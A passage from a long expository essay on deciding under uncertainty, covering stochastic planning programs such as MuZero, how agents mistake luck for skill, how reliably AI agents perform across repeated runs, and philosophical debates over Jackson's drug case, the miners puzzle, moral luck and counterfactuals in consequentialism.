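Working backwards is harder when the agent can return to the same situation, and the usual method then is value iteration. EPFL's lecture slides *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* describe a program that starts with arbitrary values for all situations and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. If γ is below 1, each round shrinks the largest error by at least that factor, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds cut it to under a hundredth of its original size. The discount makes the calculation manageable, but a consequentialist who thinks that later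 people matter as much as present ones can't treat it as a mere convenience, because even with γ = 0.99, a good that arrives a hundred steps later counts for only 37% of its value.

### Learning the odds from play

In 2019, DeepMind introduced MuZero, a program that learned its own model of a game from experience and used it to plan. It played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level without knowing the rules in advance. However, its model predicted only one next situation for each move. This suits Go, where a move always has the same effect on the board, but not the puzzle game 2048, where a new tile appears on a random empty square after every move.

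*Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined a learned model with a search over both the agent's actions and the environment's possible responses. Stochastic MuZero (2022) splits each step in two. The first part is the certain effect of the move, such as the backgammon board after a player has moved but before the opponent has rolled the dice. The second part is a random event, for which the program learns a list of possible results and their probabilities. During the search, the program favours promising moves but draws the results of random events according to their learned probabilities, so it can't plan on a lucky roll.

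*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022), a post by one of the new program's developers, reports that the program was much better than MuZero at 2048 and just as good at Go. In backgammon, it beat the program GNUbg at its top setting while searching far fewer positions than the several million GNUbg examines on average at that setting. It also learned 21 possible random events for backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and only one for Go.

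The conference abstract for Stochastic MuZero adds that some environments look random to a limited agent only because they are so large or so well hidden. The ice is an example, since it is already sound or weak when the robot sets out. A planner can use the same equation whether the randomness is real or only apparent, for the same reason that the commuter can ignore whether chance or a hidden freight train makes her late.

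### Mistaking luck for skill

Some programs learn directly from records of past behaviour, without a model. Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict which action an agent took, given the situation and the total score the agent went on to get. Once it is trained, the user specifies a high score and the program takes the action that usually came before such scores.

This works badly when some of the high scores were due to luck. If a hundred robots crossed the pond and a hundred went round, about 81 of those that crossed the ice would score 8, and none of the others would. A program that had to reproduce a score of 8 would therefore cross the ice every time. The 19 or so robots that fell in would not affect its choice, because they did not score 8.

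Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated this with a small gambling game. One act always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If the records contain equal numbers of each act, a third of the agents that scored 1 did so by gambling, so a program that has to reproduce that score gambles a third of the time and averages about −0.17. More data would not help, because the proportion would stay the same.

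They found the same problem in a simplified version of 2048. The program that copied high-scoring games won about 60% of the time, whether it learned from all five million recorded steps or only 5% of them. Their method sorts past games into groups based on what the agent did, so that the groups contain no information about how the random events turned out. It then replaces each game's score with its group's average, and the resulting program won up to about 80% of the time. In the pond example, the method would record every crossing as −3.02 and every trip round as 4, so a program that aimed for the highest recorded score would go round.

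People who copy the habits of successful investors can make the same mistake if they never look at investors who had those habits and lost their money.

### How prediction errors build up

Even a good model is more likely to make a mistake in a longer forecast. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with a probability of 0.99, its errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the rest of the forecast. The probability that n steps are all correct is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 50% after 69 steps and 37% after 100. With an accuracy of 99.9% per step, the probability falls to 50% after about 693 steps. In some systems, such as the weather, a small error also grows even if the model makes no further mistakes.

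People often apply the same arithmetic to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by using other software. TinyFish's *The exponent borrows two things nobody has measured* accepts the arithmetic as roughly right but doubts that a single success rate per step exists. Results in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) support that doubt. The study ran each of seven AI models five times on each of 100 difficult programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra typically took 33 steps and Claude Opus 5.5 took 160. If every step had a 1% chance of a fatal error, a run of typical length would avoid one 72% of the time for Astra but only 20% of the time for Opus. In fact, Astra earned full marks on 23% of its runs and Opus on 27%. Longer runs by the same model also did not score much worse than shorter ones. This is probably because agents can test their work and correct many of their mistakes,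 though one model's step may also cover more work than another's.

A planner can protect itself in a similar way by carrying out only the first act of its plan, observing the result and then planning again. Inaccurate forecasts may still lead it to choose the wrong first act, but it starts each new forecast from what actually happened.

Searching through more options doesn't correct a flawed model and can make the effect of its errors worse. If ten acts are all worth exactly 0, but the model's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. With a thousand acts, it will be about 3.2. A planner that picks the act with the highest estimate will tend to pick one that its model overrates, so the act will usually turn out worse than estimated.

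### Too many plans to check

Even with a perfect model, the planner would have too many plans to compare. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar where the taste of a salad can't be worked out from its separate ingredients. Thirty ingredients allow 2³⁰ − 1 salads, or about 1.07 billion. Judging them all at one per second would take 34 years. At a billion per second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years.

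Stenseke applies the same reasoning to a consequentialist who can ask an all-knowing oracle for the value of any plan. With n possible acts, she needs n questions to find the best single act and n(n + 1)/2 to find the best plan of one or two acts. If she may combine any number of acts, she needs 2ⁿ − 1. When a combination can have any value, she can't skip any of these questions, because any plan she hasn't asked about might be the best.

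With two acts available in each of 50 situations, there are about 10¹⁵ policies, but a program using the Bellman equation compares only 100 pairs of a situation and an act in each round. However, the number of situations can itself become enormous. A backgammon player has about 20 legal moves on average and the dice have 21 distinct results, so each turn multiplies the number of possible continuations by about 420, which gives about 13 trillion after five turns.

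Sampling partly solves this problem. The planner can simulate a limited number of futures for each act and average their scores. The number it needs depends mainly on how much the scores vary, and hardly at all on how many possible worlds there are. If the planner ran many sets of a hundred simulated crossings of the pond, the ice would look better than the long path in only about one set in 5,000. However, a small sample will usually miss rare disasters. If an act had a one-in-a-million chance of losing 50 million, its expected loss would be 50, but a hundred simulations would almost certainly show no loss at all.

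Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which seems right if "perfect" means always finding the best plan. The same limit applies to people. It is a weaker objection to consequentialism as a standard of rightness, because Bales and Railton had already argued that an agent can be judged by that standard without calculating the best act. Consequentialists can use approximate methods, but Stenseke points out that they must then say how far from the best is acceptable. A method that guarantees half the value of the best plan might be fine for a decision about salads but terrible for allocating ambulances.

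### When the agent itself varies

So far the variation has come from the world, through dice, tiles or ice. An agent can also behave differently when the world stays the same, and MuZero is an early example. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020) reports ten separate training runs on each of five Atari games, which are close to deterministic. On Q*bert, the final scores had a mean of about 237,000 and a standard deviation of about 193,000. On Ms. Pac-Man, the mean was about 210,000 and the standard deviation about 16,000.

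Language models usually add randomness deliberately, by drawing each word from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable word. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where possible, and the results still varied. One cause is that computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order can depend on how many other users the server is handling. Like List and Pivato's doubling rule, such a program may be deterministic in its full physical detail and still look random to its user.

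Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, one that succeeds four times in five gets 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. They found that consistency was low for all the models and had improved little over two years, though accuracy had risen a great deal. They also made the agents' environment less reliable by making tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2. Most models coped well, but many were still sensitive to rewording of the task. These agents therefore seem to handle some kinds of randomness in the world better than they control the randomness in their own behavior. The evidence comes from only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each.

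More recent tests show the same gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding always. One agent in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The questions were chosen partly because models had surprising trouble with them, so models may be more reliable in everyday use.

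The programming tasks of Vrdoljak and colleagues separate the two kinds of variation especially well, because the agents worked offline and nothing in the grading was random. Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 of the 100 tasks, and on all five runs on 9. For Astra, the figures were 36 and 15. If Opus had a 27% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded at least once on about 79 tasks, and probably on none of them five times. So a large part of the uncertainty about a single run comes from not knowing whether the model can do the task. The rest comes from variation in the model itself, as on the 38 tasks where Opus succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

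A user who can check the results can run Opus five times and keep a version that works. This doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. For those, she has more reason to value Astra's consistency, even though Opus can solve more of the tasks at least some of the time.

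## A doctor who must choose between a safe drug and a possible cure

In a 1991 article, the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor called Jill, whose patient John has a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. She can give him one of three drugs. Drug A is very likely to relieve the condition but will not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill has no way to tell which.

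Suppose relief is worth 80, a cure 100 and death −1,000. Suppose also that drug A is certain to bring relief and that drugs B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

A is the best choice by a wide margin, even though Jill knows that in every possible world that fits her evidence, some other drug would do better. Giving A would be foolish if the same drug did better in every world. But B does better in some worlds and C in others, and she doesn't know how to follow the instruction "give whichever one is the cure".

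The case also rules out always doing whatever is most likely to turn out best. Risberg points out in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do* that Jill knows A will not be best, so this rule would have her choose between B and C at random. The rule ignores how much better or worse the results are. If the wrong drug gave John only a little less relief than A, a result worth 70, the order and probabilities of the results would be the same, but guessing would have an expected value of 85 and she should guess. When the wrong drug would kill him, B has a higher expected value than A only if she is more than 98% sure that B is the cure.

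Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, gave a parallel case about trapped miners and credited Donald Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). In the version in *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010), ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, one miner drowns wherever the group is. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five of them on average and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers should therefore leave both shafts open unless they are more than 90% sure where the miners are, even though one miner will then certainly drown and better-informed rescuers would have saved all ten.

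### What the doctor ought to do

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a sensible doctor would give A, but they disagree about whether that is what she morally ought to do. The player in the example of the die under a cup could hope that keeping her money was also objectively right, but Jill is certain that giving A is objectively wrong.

On the objective view, she ought to give the cure. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended this kind of view with the example of Billy, who flips his hall switch as he does every evening. By a freak coincidence, this releases electricity in the house next door and burns his neighbour. Thomson held that Billy ought not to have flipped the switch, although nobody could have known this would happen. Graham (2021) tentatively defended the objective view in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*.

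In response to the worry that people seldom know which act is objectively right, G. E. Moore argued that they can be justified in saying they ought to do something if it is probably the best act. This doesn't help Jill, and Kolodny and MacFarlane doubt that it works in other cases. A driver who speeds through a blind crossing on a country road will very probably meet no other car, so speeding is probably the best act in light of all the facts, but that doesn't justify it.

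Jackson concluded that what Jill ought to do depends on her evidence. He argued that a physicist can leave others to work out how to act on a theory, but "the passage to action is the very business of ethics". In *Living with Uncertainty*, Michael Zimmerman similarly held that the right option is the one that is morally most reasonable for the agent to choose. He argued mainly that a conscientious person never knowingly does wrong. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give A, so giving A cannot be wrong.

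A review of Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, suggests a reply for the objectivist. Conscientious people avoid known wrongs because they can usually identify a permissible act. When they can't, they may knowingly choose a small wrong for fear of committing a much worse one. Krister Bykvist's *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation* supports this reply with cases of uncertainty about morality itself. Suppose someone cannot decide between two moral theories. One act is right on the first theory and terrible on the second, another is terrible on the first and right on the second, and a third is slightly wrong on both. It seems reasonable for her to choose the third, though she knows it is wrong whichever theory is true.

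Jackson's argument has a weakness of its own. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, objects that expected value is even harder to work out than actual value. A real doctor in the United States could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, in any combination, and each choice could lead to thousands of different futures. To find the expected value of one prescription, she would need the value and the probability of every one of them. So if a moral theory has to pick out an act that the agent can always identify, the evidence view fails as well. But Jill doesn't need exact figures to see that A is better than a guess, whereas no amount of calculation from her evidence would tell her which drug is the cure. (The distant effects of saving a life, such as what the patient's descendants do, are a separate problem for both views.)

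The third position is that "ought" has two senses, one for each standard, so giving A is objectively wrong but subjectively right. Parfit thought the objective sense describes the ideal, but that people should aim at subjective rightness when they decide and base blame on subjective wrongness.

### Advice from someone who knows more

Suppose that Jill's colleague Jack knows that B is the cure and tells her, "You ought to give the patient B." This seems true, and on the objective view it is. On the evidence view, however, his advice seems to be false until Jill hears and believes it, because her evidence still favours A when he speaks. If she distrusts him, it stays false, and he has no good reason to give it.

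If "ought" has two senses, Jack is right in the objective sense and Jill was right about A in the subjective sense, but then he isn't disagreeing with her. Kolodny and MacFarlane compare the contextual version of this idea to someone in Miami saying "It is warm here" and someone in Anchorage answering "No, it isn't."

They also argue that two senses of "ought" are not enough. Suppose an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will flow. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, the first rush of water will seal off shaft A and flood shaft B, so either all ten miners will live or all will die. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way, the water will divide between the shafts, and nine will live. The adviser rightly tells them to block A. But some other act would save all ten, so blocking A is not the best act given all the facts. It is also not the best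 act on the rescuers' own evidence, which still favours leaving both shafts open. The advice would be true only in a third sense of "ought", and further cases would require more senses. Jackson called this an "annoying profusion".

Kolodny and MacFarlane draw a more radical conclusion from the miners case. "If they are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A" sounds true, and so does the same sentence about shaft B. Since the miners are in one of the two, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of them, although they clearly ought to block neither. To avoid this, Kolodny and MacFarlane deny that modus ponens, the rule that "P" and "if P, then Q" together imply "Q", is always valid.

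In *The Case of the Miners*, Andrić (2013) keeps the rule and rejects the two sentences. If the miners are in A, blocking A would be the best thing that could happen, but it doesn't follow that the rescuers ought to do it. An example by Erik Carlson, discussed by Schwarz, makes this distinction easier to accept. Someone could prevent a tragedy by opening a locked safe, but she doesn't know the combination. It would be wonderful if she happened to dial the right numbers, yet it is odd to say that she ought to open the safe. Rejecting the two sentences seems better than giving up a basic rule of logic, though it still leaves the problem of advice.

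Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, offers the evidence view a better solution to that problem. Advice concerns something the listener will do later. What Jill ought to do later depends on the evidence she would have by then if she did everything she ought to do in the meantime, which includes listening to Jack. So when Jack says "You ought to give him B", this can already be true. If Jack refuses to tell her, she ought to give A. Kiesewetter acknowledges the odd consequence that whether Jack's advice is correct depends partly on his choice to share what he knows.

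### What a test is worth

Jill may also be able to use a laboratory test that always shows which drug is the cure. Suppose she can. With the result she can give the cure, worth 100, and without it she gives A, worth 80, so the test is worth 20. She should run it before she treats John if the expense, delay and discomfort together amount to less than 20 on the same scale. Finding out where the miners are is worth one life to the rescuers, because they would save ten instead of nine.

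On the objective view, the best act in light of all the facts is to give the cure at once, since this cures John without the cost of a test. Running even a cheap test would therefore be wrong, which is strange, because any competent doctor would run it. Objectivists can say that running it is sensible, but they need a second standard to explain why. On the evidence view, Jill ought to run the test and then give whichever drug it identifies.

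Real tests make mistakes, and a fairly accurate one can be worth nothing. If the test names the right drug 95% of the time, following it has an expected value of

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

which is less than the 80 she gets from A. She would give A whatever the test showed, so she has no reason to run it, even though it would raise her confidence in one drug from 50% to 95%. With an accuracy of 99%, following the test is worth 89, so the test is worth 9. For someone who maximises expected value, a test helps her choose only if at least one possible result would change what she does.

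Two tests can be valuable together when each is worthless alone. If Jill runs two tests that are each 95% accurate and make independent errors, they will agree on the right drug with a probability of 0.9025 and on the wrong drug with a probability of 0.0025. She can follow them when they agree and give A when they don't, which has an expected value of

0.9025 × 100 − 0.0025 × 1,000 + 0.095 × 80 = 95.35

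The pair is therefore worth 15.35. A doctor who valued each test separately would run neither. The safe drug also lowers the value of testing. If A didn't exist, and leaving John untreated had a value of 0, the perfect test would be worth 100 instead of 20.

### When a gamble succeeds

Now suppose that Jill runs no test, tosses a coin and gives John drug B, which cures him. She did the right thing if we judge her by the actual results, but if we judge her by her evidence, she did something terrible and was lucky.

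Andrić argues that people keep to the second verdict even when they know all the facts. If the rescuers guess correctly and save all ten miners, it is still natural to say they took an irresponsible risk and ought to have blocked neither shaft. He contrasts this with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while doing everything he could to avoid both. When Oedipus learned the truth, he judged that he had acted wrongly, despite the good evidence he had at the time. Andrić leaves this tension unresolved. It may arise because Oedipus thought killing one's father was wrong in itself, and nobody thinks that about blocking a shaft.

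Andrić also argues that the rescuers ought not to guess, because they would deserve blame for guessing and people deserve blame only for what they ought not to have done. An objectivist can deny the second premise and say, as Parfit did, that blame depends on subjective wrongness.

*Reference Frames for Expected Value*, a forum post, describes George, who mortgages his house to buy lottery tickets and wins. One commenter argued that we judge past decisions in order to make better ones later. Other people can copy George's decision to buy tickets, but they can't choose to buy winning ones, and buying tickets usually loses money. Doctors who copied Jill would make the same mistake as the programs that learned from lucky high scores, and they would kill half their patients.

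Still, there is a good case for letting results count, because other people rarely know what a doctor knew. Suppose that half the doctors who give drug B have run a test that is right 99% of the time, and the other half have guessed. If a patient dies, the probability that his doctor guessed is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or about 98%. If he recovers, it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.99), or about 34%. A hospital with no other information is right to treat the two doctors differently. Results also show whether the estimates behind a decision were good. Another commenter on the post warned that people who call every decision good if they did their best lose the chance to discover that their method is faulty. For example, if patients keep dying from the drug Jill thought was safe, she should lower the value of 80 she gave it.

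These reasons apply only while something about the decision remains unknown. Someone who already knows that Jill tossed a coin, and that the risk of death was 50%, learns nothing more about her decision from John's recovery.

Some people think results matter even then. Suppose two doctors each toss a coin between B and C, and one patient recovers while the other dies. The doctors made the same decision on the same evidence and differ only in something neither controlled. If the doctor whose patient died deserves more blame, this is what the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called moral luck. Blaming her more seems unfair, but it would be disturbing if she felt no worse than the other doctor. The dead patient's family can also demand compensation from her for a loss that the other doctor's patient did not suffer.

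A consequentialist can accept these differences without saying that her decision was worse. Compensation helps the people who suffered the loss, and the prospect of paying it gives doctors a reason to be careful when nobody can check what they knew. If the hospital knows about both coin tosses, it should discipline both doctors, because either might do the same to the next patient. The doctor in Kiesewetter's *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (2011) studies the evidence carefully and concludes that one treatment will cure her patient and the other will kill him, but the reverse is true. The hospital has no such reason to discipline her, though she may still owe the family an explanation.

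## A coin that was never tossed: is there a fact about what would have happened?

Someone who turns down a gamble may have no result to find out, unlike a doctor who gambles on a drug and sees what it does to her patient. Suppose a friend offers Ruth the bet that Samuelson offered his colleagues, in which she wins $200 if a coin lands heads and loses $100 if it lands tails. Ruth declines, and nobody ever tosses the coin. Did she make a mistake by declining?

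If chances or evidence decide the matter, she was probably wrong to decline the bet, because it had an expected gain of $50. If actual results decide it, the answer seems to depend on how the coin would have landed. Declining cost her $200 if it would have landed heads and saved her $100 if tails. She can't find out which by examining the coin, and there may be no fact about how it would have landed.

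The question would be easier if Ruth's friend had tossed the coin anyway and it had landed heads. Most people would then say that Ruth would have won, because her answer made no difference to the toss.

### Comparing an act with one that nobody performed

Consequentialists often say that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, points out that, taken literally, this makes no sense. Ruth declined the bet, so accepting it had no consequences. Declining was her only option that had any, so its consequences were trivially both the best and the worst.

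Consequentialists must therefore mean the consequences that each act would have if the agent performed it. For every act except the one performed, a claim about those consequences is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. If there are no true counterfactuals of the right kind, there is nothing to compare the actual results with. Other moral theories have a milder form of the same problem. Someone who thinks we should keep our promises unless the results would be terrible also needs to know what the results would be.

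### When a "would" statement is true

On the standard account, which comes from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the possible worlds most like ours among those where A happens. Hájek observes in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that philosophers agree on this approach to an unusual extent, though he rejects it himself.

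Lewis held that a claim about what would have happened is true only if it holds in all the most similar worlds. The coin lands heads in some of the worlds most like ours in which Ruth accepts the bet, and tails in others. So "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false, though it is true that the coin would have landed one way or the other.

Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one most similar world, but that it can be indeterminate which. A counterfactual is true if it holds whichever candidate we choose. "It would have landed heads" holds for some candidates but not others, so it is indeterminate. But "either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" holds for every candidate, so it is true, whereas for Lewis it is false.

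That sentence is an instance of conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and C, either C would have happened if A had, or C would not have happened if A had. Ordinary speech seems to support it. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz note in *Illusions of Commutativity* that denying "it would have landed heads" seems to mean the same as asserting "it would not have landed heads". But on Lewis's account, the denial is true and the assertion is false.

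The usual argument against the principle is that the coin might have landed tails, which seems to make it false that it would have landed heads. *Defending Conditional Excluded Middle* replies that there is no good independent reason to think "might" and "would" are related in this way. Even if the principle is true, however, on Stalnaker's account there is no determinate answer to whether Ruth made a mistake by declining.

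### Could there be a hidden fact?

Some philosophers think there is an answer but nobody can observe it. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, argues that the world contains basic facts about what would have happened, which he calls "counterfacts", and that nothing that actually happens determines them. Two worlds could therefore match in every actual event but differ in how Ruth's coin would have landed.

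Stalnaker had told a story that counts against this view. Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, but someone runs off with it before they can see the result. If they disagree about how it landed, one of them is right. In a second version, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the two disagree about how it would have landed. Stalnaker thought there was little temptation to say that one of them must be right. Stefánsson replies that they might also disagree about whether they are brains in vats. No observation could settle that question either, but almost everyone would agree that one of them was right.

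His main reason for believing in counterfacts is that, without them, most of the counterfactuals people accept seem to be false. On a common reading of quantum mechanics, a dropped plate has a tiny chance of flying off sideways. By Lewis's standard, it is then false that a plate still in the cupboard would have fallen if someone had dropped it. Ignoring tiny chances doesn't help, because the chance that the plate's midpoint would first touch any particular point on the floor is also tiny. We would have to say of each point that the plate wouldn't have landed there, and it would seem to follow that it wouldn't have landed anywhere. If there are counterfacts, it can be true that the plate would have fallen, and "it might have flown off" means only that the actual facts don't rule this out.

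Hájek raises several objections to counterfacts, or facts about what would have happened. A prediction that a coin will land heads is eventually made true or false by how the coin lands. Nothing similar happens with a coin that nobody tosses, and it is hard to say what kind of thing a counterfact would be. There would also have to be an enormous number of them, because every way things could have been different would need its own complete history of what would have followed. Those facts could presumably have been different too, so there would have to be further facts about how they would have differed. And what people count as true about what "would" have happened depends on the conversation they are having, so each context might need its own set of facts. If rightness depended on such statements, it would seem to vary with the conversation as well.

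The best reply to the worry that counterfacts are out of reach is that we can still have evidence about them. According to Stefánsson, a person's credence in a counterfactual should equal the chance she expects the outcome to have, given the act:

Cr(if A, would B) = Σ Cr(chance hypothesis i) × Chᵢ(B | A)

Suppose Ruth is 80% sure that the coin is fair and 20% sure that it is biased towards heads, with a 0.9 chance of landing that way. Her credence that it would have landed heads should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Similarly, anyone who has seen many plates fall has good evidence that this one would have fallen.

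This reply shows how someone could reasonably believe a counterfactual, but it does not explain why counterfacts should follow the chances if they are a separate part of reality. Stefánsson derives the link from other assumptions and concedes that this may not satisfy everyone. The reply also makes counterfacts unnecessary for choosing. All of Ruth's evidence about them comes from evidence about chances, so she could make the same choices using the chances alone.

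### A doomsday device wired to a coin

Hájek's case against objective consequentialism begins with a world in which some events are a matter of chance. A psychopath is considering building a device that will destroy the world if a fair coin lands heads and do nothing if it lands tails. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he built it, because the coin might land tails. So although building the device is one of the worst acts imaginable, no deaths count against it if acts are judged only by what would happen.

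A consequentialist can answer that the device would certainly expose billions of people to a 50% risk of death, and that being at risk is itself bad. But being at risk is much less bad than dying, so this answer still greatly understates how serious the act is.

Hájek concludes that the objective consequentialist faces a dilemma. If she admits there is no truth about how the coin would land, her theory implies too little about the device. If she insists there is one, she needs something like counterfacts. The problem also affects ordinary choices. If a man who helps an old woman across the street had gone to the pub instead, a long series of chance events would have followed, including the conception of children who will now never exist.

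### Too clumsy to choose the best arrival time

Determinism seems to remove the difficulty because, according to PhilPapers, each act has only one possible outcome if determinism is true. Hájek disagrees, because "he goes to the pub" describes many slightly different acts. The man might have arrived 24 seconds and 17 milliseconds after 6:03, or one millisecond later. Deterministic laws give a single future only from a complete and exact starting state, and small differences at the start can become large ones.

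The philosopher Caspar Hare gives a simpler example, a wheel of fortune with alternating red and black sectors. The exact force of the spin determines where the wheel stops. Hare holds that if nobody spins it, there is no fact about whether it would have stopped on red, because "if you had spun the wheel" doesn't specify how hard.

Suppose, though, that there is a fact about exactly when the man would have arrived at the pub, and that an infallible oracle tells him that arriving at 17 milliseconds would lead to a wonderful future and arriving at 18 to a terrible one. He can't use this information, because he can't time his steps to the millisecond. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness. It differs from ignorance. In Carlson's example of a locked safe, someone who learns the combination can open the safe, but the man can't choose his arrival time even when he knows which one is best.

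So the man can decide to go to the pub, but that coarse description fits more than one future. An exact description may come closer to picking out a single future, but he can't decide to do exactly what it describes. Hájek argues that no level of detail in between avoids both problems. He may be able to choose the second in which he arrives but not the tenth of a second, and even a tenth of a second leaves room for very different futures.

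*Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism* argues that whatever someone does, she could almost certainly have done something else with even better consequences. If so, objective consequentialism implies that people almost never act rightly. A consequentialist can exclude better alternatives that consist of exact movements, which people are too clumsy to choose to make. But this doesn't exclude alternatives like typing a particular sentence, which a person could easily do if she knew which sentence to type.

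Even the exact movements of one person are a very small part of the state of the world. The philosopher Hilary Greaves assumes that, under determinism, a sufficiently precise act would lead to one particular future. This seems reasonable if everything the act doesn't affect stays as it actually was, as in the case where Ruth's friend tosses the coin anyway. Hájek answers that every act slightly disturbs the electromagnetic field around it, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of light, so very little is strictly unaffected. Under determinism, a different act would also require either a small breach of the laws of nature or a different past, all the way back to the Big Bang. There may be many ways to make either change, each with different results.

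This answer is more convincing for the distant future than for the next few seconds. If a machine in another city tosses a coin a moment after Ruth declines, the disturbance from her voice is surely too weak to change how it lands. But we can be much less sure that nothing would be different a century later.

### Short-term consequences, chances and credences

Hájek considers three ways to repair objective consequentialism. One is to count only consequences that are fairly near and not too specific. If the man had gone to the pub, he would have had fun for an hour or two, whichever millisecond he arrived. This repair agrees with common sense in everyday cases, and the man's clumsiness no longer matters. But it fails for the doomsday device. The world would end at once if the coin landed heads, so the consequence is near, but it is still not true that the coin would land heads. The repair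 also ignores distant effects, which most consequentialists think count just as much as near ones.

A better repair is to give each act an expected value based on the chances of its possible outcomes if the agent performs it. An act that nobody performs has no consequences, but there can still be an actual chance of each outcome if it were performed. A fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads if someone tosses it, even if nobody ever does. If the device has a 1/2 chance of killing eight billion people, the expected number of deaths from building it is four billion. By this standard, with value measured in dollars, Ruth's refusal was a mistake however the coin would have landed.

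Chances also make clumsiness less of a problem, because they usually depend much less on small details than outcomes do. A slightly harder push moves Hare's wheel from red to black, and a slightly harder one still moves it to the next red sector. The force that a person might use covers a range containing many of these changes, so the chance of red is close to 1/2 whoever spins it. Hájek compares the effects of acts to balls falling through rows of pegs on a board. Nobody can predict the path of one ball, but if someone moves the release point to the left, the whole pile at the bottom also moves to the left. In the same way, he thinks, we can be almost certain that giving to Oxfam has a higher expected value than a killing spree. He admits that this is harder to show for distant effects than for coins. (Whether anyone has reason to expect one act to have better effects over all time is the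 problem of cluelessness, which the case of the bandit takes up.)

In *What Objective Consequentialism Must Be Like*, Vessel argues that objective consequentialists need probabilities even if determinism is true, though many philosophers think they need chances only if the world is indeterministic. In his example, a demon invites a utilitarian called Sam to flip a coin. Suppose that heads would save ten people and tails would kill a thousand. Even under determinism, there are many ways for Sam to flip the coin, and he can't control which one he uses. By Lewis's standard, it is therefore not true that the coin would land heads if Sam flipped it, nor that it would land tails. Even someone who knew every fact about the world couldn't say which result would follow, so judging Sam's options requires weighing both.

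The same approach can deal with uncertainty about what the agent herself will do later. In *Probabilism* (2023), a doctor called Stella can give Bob two injections. Both together would cure him, which is worth 10. The first without the second would harm him, which is worth −10, and giving neither is worth 0. Some philosophers say that she should give neither if she would in fact fail to give the second. Others say that she should start the treatment because she is able to finish it. *Probabilism* argues that there is no fact about what she would freely do, only a probability. If that probability is p, starting has an expected value of

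10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

so she should start if p is above 50%. If the first injection alone would kill Bob, at a value of −1,000, p would have to be above about 99%. The argument assumes that a free choice can't be settled in advance, which many philosophers deny. But someone who denies this can still use the probabilities if "Stella gives the first injection" leaves open too much about how she does it.

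Hájek's last repair is to use the agent's credences instead of chances, which turns the theory into subjective consequentialism. Credences don't require any unusual facts about the world, and they hardly ever depend on the millisecond at which someone enters a pub. However, they can be unreasonable. If the psychopath is certain that the coin will land tails, his own credences give him no reason to avoid building the device. Hájek therefore looks for limits on what a rational person may believe, such as Lewis's Principal Principle, which can be written with C for credence and ch for chance:

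C(A | ch(A) = x) = x

If the psychopath knows only that the coin is fair, his credence in heads must be 1/2. If someone is unsure of the chance, she should average over the possibilities, as Ruth did to reach 0.58. With that credence, the bet's expected gain would be 0.58 × 200 − 0.42 × 100 = $74.

Even rational credences may be too vague to rank two acts, especially when the acts differ mainly in their distant effects. Hájek accepts that it may then be indeterminate what someone should do. This seems right for some hard choices, but it would be a serious problem if most choices were like that.

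### Two chances for the same throw

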